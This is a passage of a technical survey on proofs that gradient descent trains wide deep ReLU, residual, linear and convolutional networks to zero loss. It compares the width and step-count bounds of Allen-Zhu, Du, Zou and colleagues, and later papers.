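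Every input has length one and a last coordinate of 1/√2. The fixed coordinate acts as a random bias and keeps any two inputs within 90 degrees of each other, which rules out opposite inputs. The only other condition on the data is that any two inputs are at least δ apart, with δ at most of order 1/L. The upper limit on δ excludes no dataset, since inputs that are 0.5 apart are also at least 0.01 apart. But the bounds below must use a small δ for deep networks, however well separated the data are.

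Theorem 1 requires, up to logarithms, a width of order

m ≳ n²⁴L¹²k/δ⁸

and a step size of order kδ/(n⁴L²m). With probability at least 1 − exp(−c·log²m) for some constant c, gradient descent then brings the loss below ε within order (n⁶L²/δ²)·log(1/ε) steps. The width depends on neither ε nor the input dimension d.

Theorem 2 gives a linear rate for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with random batches of b examples. A linear rate is possible because the loss can reach zero on all examples at once. Every example's gradient vanishes there, so the sampling noise that usually slows SGD near a minimum fades along with the loss. The proof follows the logarithm of the loss, which falls by a fixed amount per step on average. Random deviations grow only like the square root of the number of steps, so the average decrease eventually outweighs them.

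### Signals through many random layers

In the smooth case, the factor 2^O(L) arose because each layer could multiply errors by a constant. Allen-Zhu and colleagues use three estimates to avoid this at random initialization.

The first concerns the length of the signal. The ReLU is homogeneous (doubling its input doubles its output), so a relative error in length passes through a layer without growing. Each layer multiplies the squared length by a random factor with mean one and fluctuations of about 1/√m. The logarithms of these factors add up like the steps of a random walk, so after L layers the logarithm of the squared length has shifted by an amount of order √(L/m). For 100 layers of 10,000 neurons, this is about 0.1.

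The second concerns products of layers. Let D⁽ʰ⁾ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron in layer h that is active on the given input and a 0 for each of the others, so that x⁽ʰ⁾ = D⁽ʰ⁾W⁽ʰ⁾x⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾. For any fixed vector, the product of the factors D⁽ʰ⁾W⁽ʰ⁾ over all layers changes the length by at most a constant factor, except with probability exp(−cm/L). Multiplying the norms of the factors would give only a bound of about 2ᴸ, because a single factor can stretch some vectors by about 2. The product stretches a fixed vector much less than this because the vectors that one layer stretches most are rarely those that the next layer stretches most.

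This probability is small enough for the bound to hold simultaneously for all vectors supported on a given set of about m/L coordinates. An arbitrary vector splits into about L such pieces, whose lengths add up to at most √L times its own. The product of any number of consecutive layers therefore stretches a vector by a factor of at most order √L. A similar argument gives a bound of order √(m/k) for the products that carry errors back from the output.

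The third estimate shows that different inputs stay apart. If the outputs of one layer for two inputs are δ apart, the next layer multiplies their squared distance by at least 1 − O(δ). With δ below a small constant times 1/L, all L layers together shrink the squared distance by at most a constant factor. In the infinite-width recursion of the previous section, the ReLU has slope F′(1) = 1, which is the border between the ordered and chaotic phases. A small angle θ between two inputs becomes about θ − θ²/(3π) after one layer, so 1/θ grows by roughly 0.1 per layer. Two inputs 0.1 radians apart are still 0.049 radians apart after 100 layers. With softplus, the angle would be below 10⁻²⁵.

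### Counting the sign changes

During training the weights move. Suppose that each matrix W⁽ʰ⁾ stays within distance ω of its starting value in spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that in any layer, for any training input, at most order

mω^(2/3)L

neurons then have a different sign than at the start.

The exponent 2/3 comes from balancing bounds on two kinds of neuron. The m inputs to a layer's neurons start as Gaussians of size about 1/√m, and moving the weights changes the vector of inputs by at most ρ in length. A neuron flips only if its input changes by more than its starting size. For a threshold ξ, about ξm^(3/2) neurons start within ξ of zero, and all of them might flip. Any other neuron needs a change of at least ξ to flip, and at most ρ²/ξ² neurons can change that much. The two counts are equal at ξ = ρ^(2/3)/√m,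 where each is mρ^(2/3). Since ρ is of order ωL^(3/2), the number of flips is at most of order mω^(2/3)L. Ignoring constants, a movement of 10⁻⁶ in a network with ten hidden layers flips at most about one neuron in a thousand.

Determining ρ is the hard part because the bounds on neuron flips and on changes in layer inputs depend on each other. If few neurons flip in the lower layers, the inputs to the next layer change little, and so few neurons flip there. A layer-by-layer induction that lost a constant factor at each step would again give a bound exponential in depth.

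The proof instead writes the change at layer h as a sum of contributions, one for each layer below. The product of the initial random matrices multiplies the size of each contribution by at most order √L. There are at most L contributions of size ω, so the total is at most of order ωL^(3/2). The flipped neurons also contribute, but their contributions start from vectors with few non-zero coordinates, and after passing through the random layers these add only a lower-order term.

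These bounds hold for every set of weights within distance ω of the initial weights. They must cover every such set because the change in the weights during training depends on their random initial values.

### A large gradient wherever the loss is large

Theorem 3 covers all weights within a distance ω of order δ^(3/2)/(n^(9/2)L⁶) of the start, up to logarithms. There the gradient satisfies

‖∇Φ‖² ≥ c·(δm/(kn²))·Φ

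for some constant c. This is a PL inequality, so the region contains no saddle point or local minimum with positive loss. The factor m comes from the standard parameterisation and cancels against the 1/m in the step size. The lower bound uses only the gradient with respect to the last hidden layer, much as the smooth proof used only that layer's part of the kernel matrix.

At random initialization, the argument begins with the example i that has the largest error. About a δ/n fraction of the neurons in the last hidden layer receive an input within about δ/(n√m) of zero on example i, but an input several times larger on every other example. This holds because the outputs of the layer below are at least of order δ apart for different examples.

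The proof then splits off a small independent random part of each such neuron's weight vector. This part is just large enough to determine whether the neuron is active on example i, but too small to change its state on any other example. The neuron's gradient therefore takes one of two values with equal probability. These values differ by the contribution of example i, so they cannot both be small.

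About δm/n neurons each contribute a squared gradient of order ‖eᵢ‖²/k, where eᵢ is the error on example i. The largest squared error is at least 1/n of the total, which gives the bound above. Li and Liang had used this idea for two layers. It also makes quantitative the argument that the limit matrix H∞ is positive definite. Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, proved the matching statement for two layers, that when all inputs share a fixed positive last coordinate, λ₀ is positive exactly when the inputs are separated, and is then at least of order δ/n².

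Moving the weights switches some neurons on or off, which changes the gradient. This change grows like ω^(1/3), and the radius in Theorem 3 is the distance at which it could cancel the lower bound on the gradient.

### Semi-smoothness in place of smoothness

A large gradient does not guarantee progress if the loss can bend upwards abruptly along the step. For a loss with a Lipschitz gradient, the error of the linear prediction for a step V is at most a constant times ‖V‖², so a small enough step always reduces the loss. The ReLU network has no such bound, and Theorem 4 replaces it with a weaker one. For weights W and steps V within the region, and up to constants and logarithms,

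Φ(W + V) ≤ Φ(W) + ⟨∇Φ(W), V⟩ + ω^(1/3)L²√(nm/k)·√Φ(W)·‖V‖ + (nL²m/k)·‖V‖².

Allen-Zhu and colleagues call this property semi-smoothness. The last term is the usual second-order one. The third term is new and comes from the neurons whose signs have changed. It is proportional to ‖V‖, so smaller steps do not make it negligible compared with the expected decrease.

For a step of gradient descent, V = −η∇Φ(W), the expected decrease is at least of order η(δm/(kn²))Φ, and the third term is at most of order η(nL²m/k)ω^(1/3)Φ. Both bounds are proportional to ηΦ, so changing the step size doesn't affect which is larger. For the decrease to be larger, ω must be at most of order δ³/(n⁹L⁶). If it is, and the step size is small enough to control the last term, each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − c·ηδm/(kn²).

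Allen-Zhu and colleagues also examined the loss surface of a practical network, the 19-layer convolutional VGG19, during training on the image dataset CIFAR-10. They plotted the loss along the gradient direction and along the direction of most negative curvature at six points between epochs 5 and 160. Following the gradient was enough to reduce the loss at each point, and they saw no need to search for negative curvature. Because weights in practice often move further than the theorem allows, the plots suggest that the favourable geometry extends beyond the region the proof covers.

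### Where n²⁴L¹²/δ⁸ comes from

The proof ends in the same way as the earlier ones. If the loss decays at the rate above, the weights move a total distance of at most order n³√k/(δ√m), and the network must be wide enough to keep this within the allowed ω. The table gives the required width m, omitting constants and logarithms.

| Requirement | Largest allowed ω | Resulting width |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient stays large (Theorem 3) | δ^(3/2)/(n^(9/2)L⁶) | n¹⁵L¹²k/δ⁵ |
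| Every step reduces the loss (Theorem 4) | δ³/(n⁹L⁶) | n²⁴L¹²k/δ⁸ |

The semi-smoothness term accounts for the last factor of n⁹/δ³. Allen-Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the exponents to the non-smoothness of the ReLU and did not try to reduce them. For n = 100, L = 10 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 10⁶⁸ neurons per layer. Since δ is at most of order 1/L, the factor 1/δ⁸ contributes at least another L⁸ on top of the explicit L¹², so the required width grows with depth at least as fast as L²⁰.

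Later papers report this width differently. Zou and Gu and *Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets* (2022) both give n²⁴L¹²k/δ⁸, which agrees with the proof. The δ⁻⁴ dependence comes from Zou and Gu's own improved bound, n⁸L¹²k/δ⁴. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2021) attributes an order of n⁸ to both results, but this is correct only for Zou and Gu's.

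The figure n³⁰L³⁰·log²(1/ε) comes from the first version of the paper, which assumed a width of (nL/δ)³⁰ up to logarithms and a factor log²(1/ε). Du, Lee and colleagues objected that this width grows with the desired accuracy, so the result did not guarantee that any single network would reach zero loss. Allen-Zhu and colleagues then removed the dependence on ε with a small change to the proof.

The paper is inconsistent about how the width required for SGD depends on the batch size b. Theorem 2 divides by b, but the explicit choice of width in its proof, n²⁴L¹²bk/δ⁸, multiplies by b, and Zou and Gu quote the version in the proof. Repeating the calculation in the table with the distance bound for SGD, n^(7/2)√k/(δ√(bm)), gives n²⁵L¹²k/(bδ⁸). This supports Theorem 2 and agrees with Theorem 1 when the batch is the whole training set.

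A bound polynomial in L is not always smaller than an exponential one. Du, Lee and colleagues pointed out that common networks such as VGG have about 16 layers, while datasets such as ImageNet have about a million images. With L = 16 and n = 10⁶, n²⁴L¹² exceeds n⁴ by a factor of about 10¹³⁴. The exponential bound for smooth activations is therefore smaller unless its exponential factor grows by more than about 10⁸ per layer.

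Allen-Zhu and colleagues replied that the theorem for smooth activations also contains 1/λ₀, which might be exponential in depth, as it is for softplus. Both theorems require networks far too wide to build, so the ReLU theorem mattered mainly for showing that a plain fully connected network does not need a width exponential in its depth to train to zero loss.

### How close the network stays to its linearisation

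The same estimates measure how far the network is from the kernel regime. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler had shown that the tangent kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinite width. Theorem 5 gives a bound at finite width, for every set of weights within distance ω of the start and for any fixed input of length one, including inputs outside the training set. Up to logarithms:

- the gradient of the output with respect to the weights changes by a relative amount of at most order ω^(1/3)L³;
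- the tangent kernel of two inputs changes by at most the same order, relative to the size of the kernel;
- the output differs from its linear approximation at the start by at most order L³ω^(4/3)√m.

For fixed n, L, k and δ, training moves the weights by a distance of order 1/√m, which makes each of the three bounds of order m^(−1/6). Halving the bound on the error of the linear approximation therefore takes 64 times the width. The smooth proof bounds the change in the kernel matrix by order 1/√m, so halving that bound takes only 4 times the width. The ReLU rate is slower because the bound on the number of sign changes grows as the 2/3 power of the distance the weights move.

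The third bound implies that the trained weights also nearly solve the linear regression problem with the initial gradients as fixed features.

### Other losses

The lower bound on the gradient holds for any vector in place of the errors. Allen-Zhu and colleagues first prove it for one fixed vector and then extend it to all vectors at once. They can therefore insert the gradient of a different loss with respect to the network's output, and the rest of the proof changes little. Theorem 6 collects the results for losses with a Lipschitz gradient:

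| Loss, as a function of the output | Guarantee | Steps, in terms of ε | Width, in terms of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfies a PL inequality, possibly non-convex | Loss within ε of the minimum | log(1/ε) | No dependence |
| Convex | Loss within ε of the minimum | 1/ε | log(1/ε) |
| Non-convex and bounded | Gradient with respect to the output below ε | 1/ε² | 1/ε |
| Cross-entropy | Every training example classified correctly | No dependence | No dependence |

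Only the PL case, which includes the squared loss, gives convergence to the minimum at a linear rate with a fixed width. For the cross-entropy loss, which is positive at all finite weights, the theorem instead gives perfect training accuracy, for which a loss below a fixed constant is enough. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also sketch versions of the theory for convolutional networks (Theorem 7) and residual networks (Theorem 8).

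### Two classes and a weaker separation condition

Zou and colleagues start from classification. The labels are +1 and −1, and the loss on an example is ℓ(y·f(x)), which depends on whether the output has the right sign and by how much. The output weights stay fixed, half at +1 and half at −1, and gradient descent trains every hidden layer, including the first. The loss ℓ must be decreasing, tend to zero for large arguments and have a bounded second derivative. Its slope must also satisfy

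−ℓ′(z) ≥ min{α₀, α₁ℓ(z)ᵖ}

for positive constants α₀ and α₁ and some p of at most 1. This prevents the slope from vanishing while the loss is still large. Zou and colleagues list the hinge, cross-entropy and exponential losses as examples of the slope condition. Of these, only the cross-entropy also has a bounded second derivative, so it is the main case that the theorem covers.

The proof follows a similar plan. It derives estimates at the random start, shows that few neurons switch on or off in a small region around it, bounds the gradient from below there, and checks that gradient descent reaches the target loss ε before it can leave the region. The required width does not depend on ε when the exponent p is below ½, but it includes a factor of log(1/ε) at p = ½ and a factor of ε^(1−2p) above ½. For the cross-entropy, p = 1 and the factor is 1/ε, so no finite width guarantees convergence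 to zero loss.

A fixed width is enough to classify every training example correctly. A misclassified example has a loss of at least ℓ(0), so no example is misclassified once the average loss is below ℓ(0)/n.

The main improvement is a weaker assumption on the data, which requires only inputs with different labels to be separated, by a distance φ. Two nearly identical inputs with the same label cause no difficulty, because the loss always pushes both outputs in the same direction and their gradients reinforce each other. In regression, two such inputs might have slightly different targets, and the network would have to tell them apart to reach zero loss.

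Zou and colleagues argue that their condition is more realistic, since φ stays fixed when there is a margin between the classes. But the smallest distance between any two of n independent samples usually shrinks as n grows. The advantage depends on the labels, however, because with random labels, close neighbours often belong to different classes and φ becomes about as small as δ.

| | Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
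|---|---|---|
| Task | Regression with k outputs; other losses by extension | Classification into two classes |
| Loss in the main theorem | Squared loss | Decreasing losses such as cross-entropy |
| Inputs | Length one, last coordinate 1/√2 | Length one, last coordinate any constant between 0 and 1 |
| Separation | δ between all pairs | φ between pairs with different labels |
| Limit on the separation | At most order 1/L | At most order 1/L |
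| Initial variance of hidden weights | 2/m | 2/m |
| Layers that keep their initial weights | First and output layer | Output layer |
| Width for gradient descent | n²⁴L¹²k/δ⁸ | n²⁶L³⁸/φ⁸, and up to 1/ε more for cross-entropy |
| Steps for gradient descent | (n⁶L²/δ²)·log(1/ε) | n⁸L⁹/φ², plus n⁶L⁹/(φ²ε) for cross-entropy |
| Width for SGD | n²⁵L¹²k/(bδ⁸) | n²⁸L³⁸/φ⁸, and up to 1/ε² more for cross-entropy |

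The table omits constants and logarithms. If the classes are well separated but some inputs within a class nearly coincide, φ can be so much larger than δ that the second width is smaller than the first, despite its higher powers of n and L. For deep networks, the first width tends to be smaller because its explicit power of L is 12 instead of 38.

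## Residual networks and the cost of depth, from 2018

A plain fully connected ReLU network can train to zero loss at a width polynomial in its depth L, but the proven bounds contain large powers of L. In practice, plain networks also become harder to train as they get deeper, and the best-known designs stopped at about 20 layers. In 2016, He and colleagues reached 152 layers with residual networks (ResNets), in which each layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Two of the papers that proved convergence for deep networks in November 2018 also covered residual networks, but they differ on how much the residual architecture helps.

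### The theorem for smooth activations

A residual layer has a skip connection, which copies the input unchanged, and a trainable branch, which multiplies the input by a weight matrix and applies the activation. The residual scale τ multiplies the trainable branch before the layer adds the two together. In the network of Du, Lee and colleagues, the first layer is an ordinary one, and the others are

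x⁽ʰ⁾ = x⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾ + (τ/√m) σ(W⁽ʰ⁾x⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾), with h running from 2 to L and τ = c/L,

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. The output is again a·x⁽ᴸ⁾, all weights start as standard Gaussians, and gradient descent trains all of them. Practical networks usually skip two or more layers at a time, and engineers often start the trainable branch with small weights, which has much the same effect as a small τ. As L grows with τ = c/L, the recursion approaches a differential equation, which is the idea behind neural ODEs.

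The assumptions on the data, activation and loss are those of the theorem for plain networks with smooth activations. With q as before and λ₀ now computed for the residual network, Theorem 6.1 requires a width of at least order

m ≳ max{ n⁴/(λ₀⁴L⁶), n²/(λ₀²L²), n/q, n² log(Ln/q)/λ₀² }

and a step size of at most order λ₀L²/n². The loss after k steps is then at most (1 − ηλ₀/2)ᵏ times its initial value. The factor 2^O(L) from the plain network has disappeared from both conditions.

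The factor disappears because each residual layer changes its input only slightly. In a plain network, a layer can multiply an incoming error by a constant C, so L layers can multiply it by Cᴸ. In a residual network, the skip connection passes the error on unchanged, and the trainable branch adds at most a multiple of order 1/L, so L layers multiply the error by at most

(1 + C/L)ᴸ ≤ eᶜ (here with C in the exponent),

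which does not depend on L. For softplus with c = ½, the proof's constants give a factor of about 1 + 2/L per layer when it tracks how weight changes spread, and so at most 7.4 in total. The corresponding factor for a plain softplus network is just over 4 per layer, or more than a million for ten layers.

The skip connections also protect the smallest eigenvalue. Each residual layer adds a random quantity to every neuron's value, independent of that value because the layer has fresh weights. Covariances of independent quantities add, so the covariance matrix of a neuron's values on two inputs can only grow from layer to layer. Two inputs that the first layer separates therefore stay separated at any depth. Du, Lee and colleagues deduce that λ₀ is at least μ/L², where μ is positive and depends only on the data and the activation. They prove that μ is positive by a compactness argument, which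 does not give its size. The factor 1/L² is τ², which enters because the gradient with respect to a residual layer's weights carries a factor τ.

### Checking the width and the number of steps

In their introduction, Du, Lee and colleagues say that the theorem requires a width of order n⁴L² and a number of steps of order n² log(1/ε), ignoring factors that depend only on the data and the activation. If we set λ₀ = μ/L² in the theorem and treat μ as a constant, the first condition on the width becomes n⁴L⁸/L⁶ = n⁴L², which matches, but the last becomes n²L⁴ log(Ln/q), which is larger once L exceeds roughly n. The step size becomes of order 1/n², so each step is guaranteed to reduce the loss by a fraction of order ηλ₀ = 1/(n²L²). The number of steps is therefore of order n²L² log(1/ε), which is L² times the stated figure.

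The proof also contains a slip that affects the powers of L. It bounds the movement of every weight matrix by a quantity with a factor 1/L, which is correct only for the residual layers. The gradients of the first layer and the output weights lack the factor τ, so these weights can move L times as far. Without the factor 1/L for these weights, the same estimates give n⁴/(λ₀⁴L⁴) for the first width condition and λ₀/n² for the step size.

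The proof avoids both problems if it uses the part of the kernel matrix that comes from the output weights a. This part is the matrix of inner products of the last layer's outputs, and it has no factor τ². The covariance argument applies to all n inputs at once, so the smallest eigenvalue of this part is at least that of the covariance matrix after the first layer, whatever the depth. The remaining estimates give a width of order n⁴ and n² log(1/ε) steps, with depth entering only through log L.

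| Version of the argument | Width | Steps, times log(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary in the paper | n⁴L² | n² |
| Theorem 6.1 with λ₀ = μ/L² | n⁴L², or n²L⁴ if L exceeds about n | n²L² |
| With the movement bound corrected | n⁴L⁴ | n²L⁴ |
| Using the output weights' part of the kernel | n⁴ | n² |

The table omits constants, logarithms other than log(1/ε), the failure probability and data-dependent factors. In every version the dependence on depth is at most polynomial, so the main conclusion still holds. But the result in the last row is little evidence that training the hidden layers helps, because training only the output weights, a convex problem, would have the same kind of guarantee. Allen-Zhu and colleagues avoided this confusion by keeping the output layer fixed in their theorems. They noted that in some parameter regimes, training all layers can amount to training only the last one.

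### ReLU residual networks and the dispute over depth

Allen-Zhu and colleagues sketched a version of their theory for a ReLU network with L − 1 residual layers of the form

x⁽ʰ⁾ = σ(x⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾ + τW⁽ʰ⁾x⁽ʰ⁻¹⁾),

followed by one plain hidden layer and the output layer. The activation is applied after the addition, so the trainable branch is linear. The weights start with variance 2/m, and τ is at most of order 1/(L log m). By Theorem 8, gradient descent and SGD bring the squared loss below ε in a number of steps polynomial in n, L and 1/δ, times log(1/ε). The required width is polynomial in the same quantities. The paper does not give the exponents.

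The proof is easier for residual networks. For the plain network, ruling out growth of order 2ᴸ in products of many layers required a delicate argument. With residual layers, multiplying the norms of the factors is enough, because each is at most 1 plus a small multiple of 1/L, so the product stretches no vector by more than a factor of 1.01. The bound on the number of neurons that switch on or off also falls from mω^(2/3)L to mω^(2/3), where ω is the distance the weights have moved.

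The proof that inputs stay separated also changes. For any two inputs, at least half the neurons start with values so large on both inputs that the later corrections cannot turn them off. The ReLU acts as the identity on these neurons in every residual layer, so the difference between the two inputs stays almost unchanged.

Du, Lee and colleagues required a width exponential in the depth L for plain networks but polynomial in L for residual ones, and presented this as an exponential improvement that shows the advantage of residual architectures. Allen-Zhu and colleagues replied that the improvement does not hold for the ReLU, since their own bounds are polynomial in L for both architectures.

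Comparing the two upper bounds cannot settle whether residual connections help, because the large bound for plain networks may only reflect a weak proof. The limiting kernel shows when they help in the kernel regime. In the earlier example of two inputs with inner product 0.9, λ₀ for a plain softplus network falls to about 10⁻⁶ after ten layers. For the softplus residual network, the covariance argument shows that the smallest eigenvalue of the full kernel matrix stays above 0.03 at every depth. A very wide plain softplus network therefore trains exponentially more slowly as its depth grows, while the residual network does not. For the ReLU, whose kernel does not degenerate exponentially, Allen-Zhu and colleagues are right that no exponential gap exists. There is also no exponential gap for activations with mean zero under a Gaussian input, such as tanh, whose limiting kernel becomes better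 conditioned with depth.

### How large the residual scale can be

Both theorems take τ of order 1/L or smaller. In *Stabilize Deep ResNet with A Sharp Scaling Factor τ*, Huishuai Zhang and colleagues (2019) showed that ReLU residual networks converge at a linear rate for τ as large as order 1/(√L log m). They also proved that if τ exceeds 1/√L by a factor of any fixed positive power of L, the signal grows without bound as the network gets deeper, so this upper limit on τ is sharp up to a logarithmic factor.

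A short calculation for the ReLU layer above explains the threshold. The trainable branch adds a random vector τWx whose squared length is about 2τ² times that of x. Its entries are as likely to be negative as positive, so on average it neither lengthens nor shortens x to first order in τ. The ReLU then removes at most half of the added squared length. In a wide network, each layer therefore multiplies the squared length of the signal by a factor between 1 + τ² and 1 + 2τ². Over L layers, the growth is bounded if τ²L is bounded, and exponential in τ²L otherwise.

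| Residual scale τ | Growth of the squared length over 100 layers |
|---|---|
| 1/L = 0.01 | 1.01 to 1.02 |
| 1/√L = 0.1 | 2.7 to 7.2 |
| L^(−1/4) ≈ 0.32 | 1.4·10⁴ to 8·10⁷ |
| 1 | 10³⁰ to 5·10⁴⁷ |

The threshold depends on the design of the layer. In the network of Du, Lee and colleagues, the activation sits inside the trainable branch. Softplus and the ReLU are never negative, so the corrections from successive layers add up instead of partly cancelling. In a wide network, a neuron's average value grows by a factor of at least 1 + 0.4τ per layer. With τ = 1/√L this compounds to roughly e^(0.4√L), which is almost 50 for 100 layers and keeps growing with depth. For that layer and these activations, a scale of order 1/L is therefore necessary, not just convenient for the proof. With tanh in the branch, the corrections have mean zero and 1/√L is again enough to keep the signal bounded.

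The scale τ also affects the required width. At τ of order 1/(√L log m), Zhang and colleagues need a width of order n²⁴L⁷k/δ⁸ for k outputs, up to logarithms, compared with n²⁴L¹²k/δ⁸ for the plain network. At 1/(L log m), the requirement falls to the larger of L and n²⁴k/δ⁸, and they conclude that training a deep residual network can be as easy as training a two-layer one. But at this smaller scale, where the width requirement is weakest, the network starts out almost shallow. With 100 layers of 10,000 neurons, all the residual layers together initially change the squared length of the signal by less than 0.03 per cent.

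Frei, Cao and Gu (2019), in *Algorithm-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Deep Residual Networks*, showed that a width growing only with the logarithm of the depth is enough to guarantee a small test error as well as a small training error. They were responding to earlier generalization bounds, mostly for networks without skip connections, which grow exponentially with depth.

Li, Luo and Yip (2020), in *Towards an Understanding of Residual Networks Using Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, lowered the power of n from four to three for residual networks with smooth activations. Earlier proofs bound how far the weights move and infer from that how much the kernel can change, whereas this paper tracks the kernel itself. Under gradient flow, the rate of change of each kernel entry is a sum of the errors on the training examples, each weighted by a further kernel that takes three inputs.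 That kernel's rate of change involves a kernel with four inputs, and so on, forming the hierarchy in the title. Bounding these higher kernels gives a tighter estimate of the change in the original kernel than bounding the weights' movement does.

Gulcu (2019), in *Stronger Convergence Results for Deep Residual Networks*, reduced the required width to one that is linear in n and independent of depth. The network is that of Du, Lee and colleagues, with τ = c/L and a smooth activation, except that the output weights stay fixed. The proof applies a general theorem about least-squares problems to the Jacobian, the matrix whose n rows are the gradients of the network's predictions. The theorem assumes that, within a ball of radius 4‖e(0)‖/α around the starting point, where e(0) is the vector of initial errors, the singular values of the Jacobian lie between α and β and the Jacobian changes at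 a bounded rate. Gradient descent with a small enough step size η then stays inside the ball, and each step multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ηα²/2.

The kernel matrix is the Jacobian times its transpose, so α² plays the role of λ₀. Gulcu assumes that the Jacobian has full rank, whereas Du, Lee and colleagues derive this from the condition that no two inputs are parallel. Full rank guarantees that α is positive but gives no positive lower limit on it. In the earlier example of 20 inputs on half a circle, α² is only about 5·10⁻²¹. A width linear in n is therefore informative only for data where α does not shrink quickly as n grows.

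### What depth does to the kernel

Even when a plain ReLU network trains well, its kernel loses information as the network gets deeper. For the ReLU, the recursion for the inner product ρ of two inputs' layer outputs has a closed form. Each wide layer changes ρ to

ρ′ = (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ(π − arccos ρ))/π.

Two orthogonal inputs start with correlation ρ = 0, which rises to 0.318 after one layer, 0.494 after two and 0.605 after three. The correlation between any two inputs approaches 1 as the depth L grows, so the matrix of inner products of the layer outputs approaches the all-ones matrix, which is singular. The convergence is slow, with 1 − ρ shrinking like 1/L².

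The full tangent kernel behaves differently because it sums contributions from all layers. Each lower layer's contribution includes a factor 1 − arccos(ρ)/π for every layer above it, and these factors keep the entries for different inputs well below the diagonal ones. With the diagonal scaled to 1, the entry for any two distinct inputs tends to ¼ as the depth grows. The eigenvalues of the kernel matrix then tend to ¾ and (n + 3)/4, so the matrix does not become singular, and a very wide and very deep plain ReLU network still fits its training data quickly.

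If the kernel takes the value ¼ for every pair of distinct inputs, a new input is equally similar to every training example under it, so kernel regression predicts the same number, Σᵢyᵢ/(n + 3), for every input outside the training set. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2020) describe this degeneracy in *Why Do Deep Residual Networks Generalize Better than Deep Feedforward Networks?* and prove that the functions associated with the plain network's kernel become unlearnable as depth goes to infinity. They show that the kernel of a residual network does not degenerate in this way, and offer this as a partial explanation for why deep residual networks predict better.

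A simple residual layer shows why. Let the trainable branch be Vσ(Wx), where V is a second random matrix that gives the branch mean zero, and normalise the branch so that its output has the same norm as x. A wide layer then replaces ρ with a weighted average of ρ and ρ′, with weights proportional to 1 and τ². If τ = 1/√L, each layer moves the correlation 1/(L + 1) as far as a plain layer would, and the total movement over L layers stays bounded. The table follows two orthogonal inputs through wide networks of each kind.

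| Layers | Plain ReLU: correlation of the outputs | Plain ReLU: tangent kernel, diagonal scaled to 1 | Residual with τ = 1/√L: correlation of the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.27 | 0.25 |

As the residual network gets deeper, the correlation of its outputs approaches about 0.25 for orthogonal inputs and a different limit for inputs at a different angle. The outputs of a very deep residual network therefore still reflect how similar two inputs were. If τ shrinks faster than 1/√L, for example like 1/L, the correlation approaches that of the inputs, and the residual layers don't contribute to the limit.

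### Deep linear networks

Deep linear networks have no activation function, so they can be used to study the effect of depth on its own. The network multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices, so it can only represent linear functions, however deep it is. A wide layer does not change the correlation between two inputs, and the kernel does not degenerate. The loss is still non-convex in the weights because the output depends on their product. Global convergence here means reaching the least-squares optimum, which can have a positive loss.

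The remaining issue is the random initialization. As in a ReLU network, Gaussian weights make the logarithm of a vector's squared length follow a random walk through the layers. Over L layers of width m, it drifts by about −L/m and fluctuates by about √(2L/m), so both are small only if the width is large compared with the depth. In a network with 1,000 layers of 10 neurons, a typical vector's squared length shrinks by a factor of about 10⁴⁵, and the gradients are also tiny.

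Du and Hu (2019), in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, proved that gradient descent converges to a global minimum when width grows in proportion to depth. Let r be the rank of the input data, κ the condition number and k the number of outputs. If every hidden layer has at least order L·r·k·κ³ neurons, up to logarithms, gradient descent from a Gaussian initialization converges at a linear rate, in order κ log(1/ε) steps regardless of depth. Shamir had shown in 2018 that for linear networks with one neuron per layer, gradient descent can need a number of steps exponential in L.

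Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020), in *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks*, showed that the factor L in the required width comes from the Gaussian initialization. If each weight matrix starts as a suitably scaled random orthogonal matrix, the product of any number of them preserves lengths exactly, and the width their proof requires does not depend on depth. They also proved that with Gaussian weights, if the width grows no faster than L^(1−δ) for some δ > 0, gradient descent needs a number of steps exponential in a power of L. The dependence on depth in the Gaussian case is therefore not an artefact of the proof, but it is linear in L, far below the powers of L in the theorems for ReLU networks.

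Residual connections remove the same factor. Hardt and Ma had shown in 2016 that in linear residual networks, the gradient vanishes only at global minima within a large region around zero weights. *On the Global Convergence of Training Deep Linear ResNets* (Zou, Long and Gu, 2020) turned this into a convergence theorem for gradient descent and SGD. The input and output matrices stay fixed, and all the hidden weights start at zero, so every residual layer begins as the identity and no small τ is needed. With random Gaussian input and output matrices, the required width is smaller than Du and Hu's by a factor of order κL, so it no longer depends on depth. With input and output matrices built from identity matrices, a width of d + k is enough, where d is the input dimension.

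## Convolutional networks, from 2018

Two of the groups that proved convergence for deep fully connected networks in November 2018 also covered convolutional networks, which are used mainly for images. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch of the layer below and applies the same weights to every patch. Theorem 7.1 of Du, Lee and colleagues covers a convolutional residual network with a smooth activation, and Theorem 7 of Allen-Zhu and colleagues a ReLU network whose lower layers are convolutional.

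Earlier proofs for convolutional networks covered only one hidden layer and assumed random inputs. Allen-Zhu and colleagues divide them into those that require non-overlapping patches, such as Brutzkus and Globerson (2017), and those that allow overlaps, such as Goel, Klivans and Meka (2018). Most assumed Gaussian inputs, but Goel and colleagues assumed a bounded, symmetric distribution with identity covariance. The 2018 theorems for deep networks make no assumption about the distribution of the images.

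### What convolution changes in the proof

An image has p positions, or pixels. A hidden layer holds m numbers, called channels, at each position, so the width m is now the number of channels. The next layer's values at position α depend on a patch, the vector of sm numbers formed by the channels at the s positions around α. Each channel r of the new layer has one filter, a weight vector wᵣ of length sm that is the same at all p positions, and its value at α is σ(wᵣ·patch), up to scaling.

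For a 32 by 32 image, a convolutional layer with 3 by 3 patches and 100 channels in and out has 90,000 weights, while a fully connected layer between the same two sets of 102,400 neurons would have about 10 billion.

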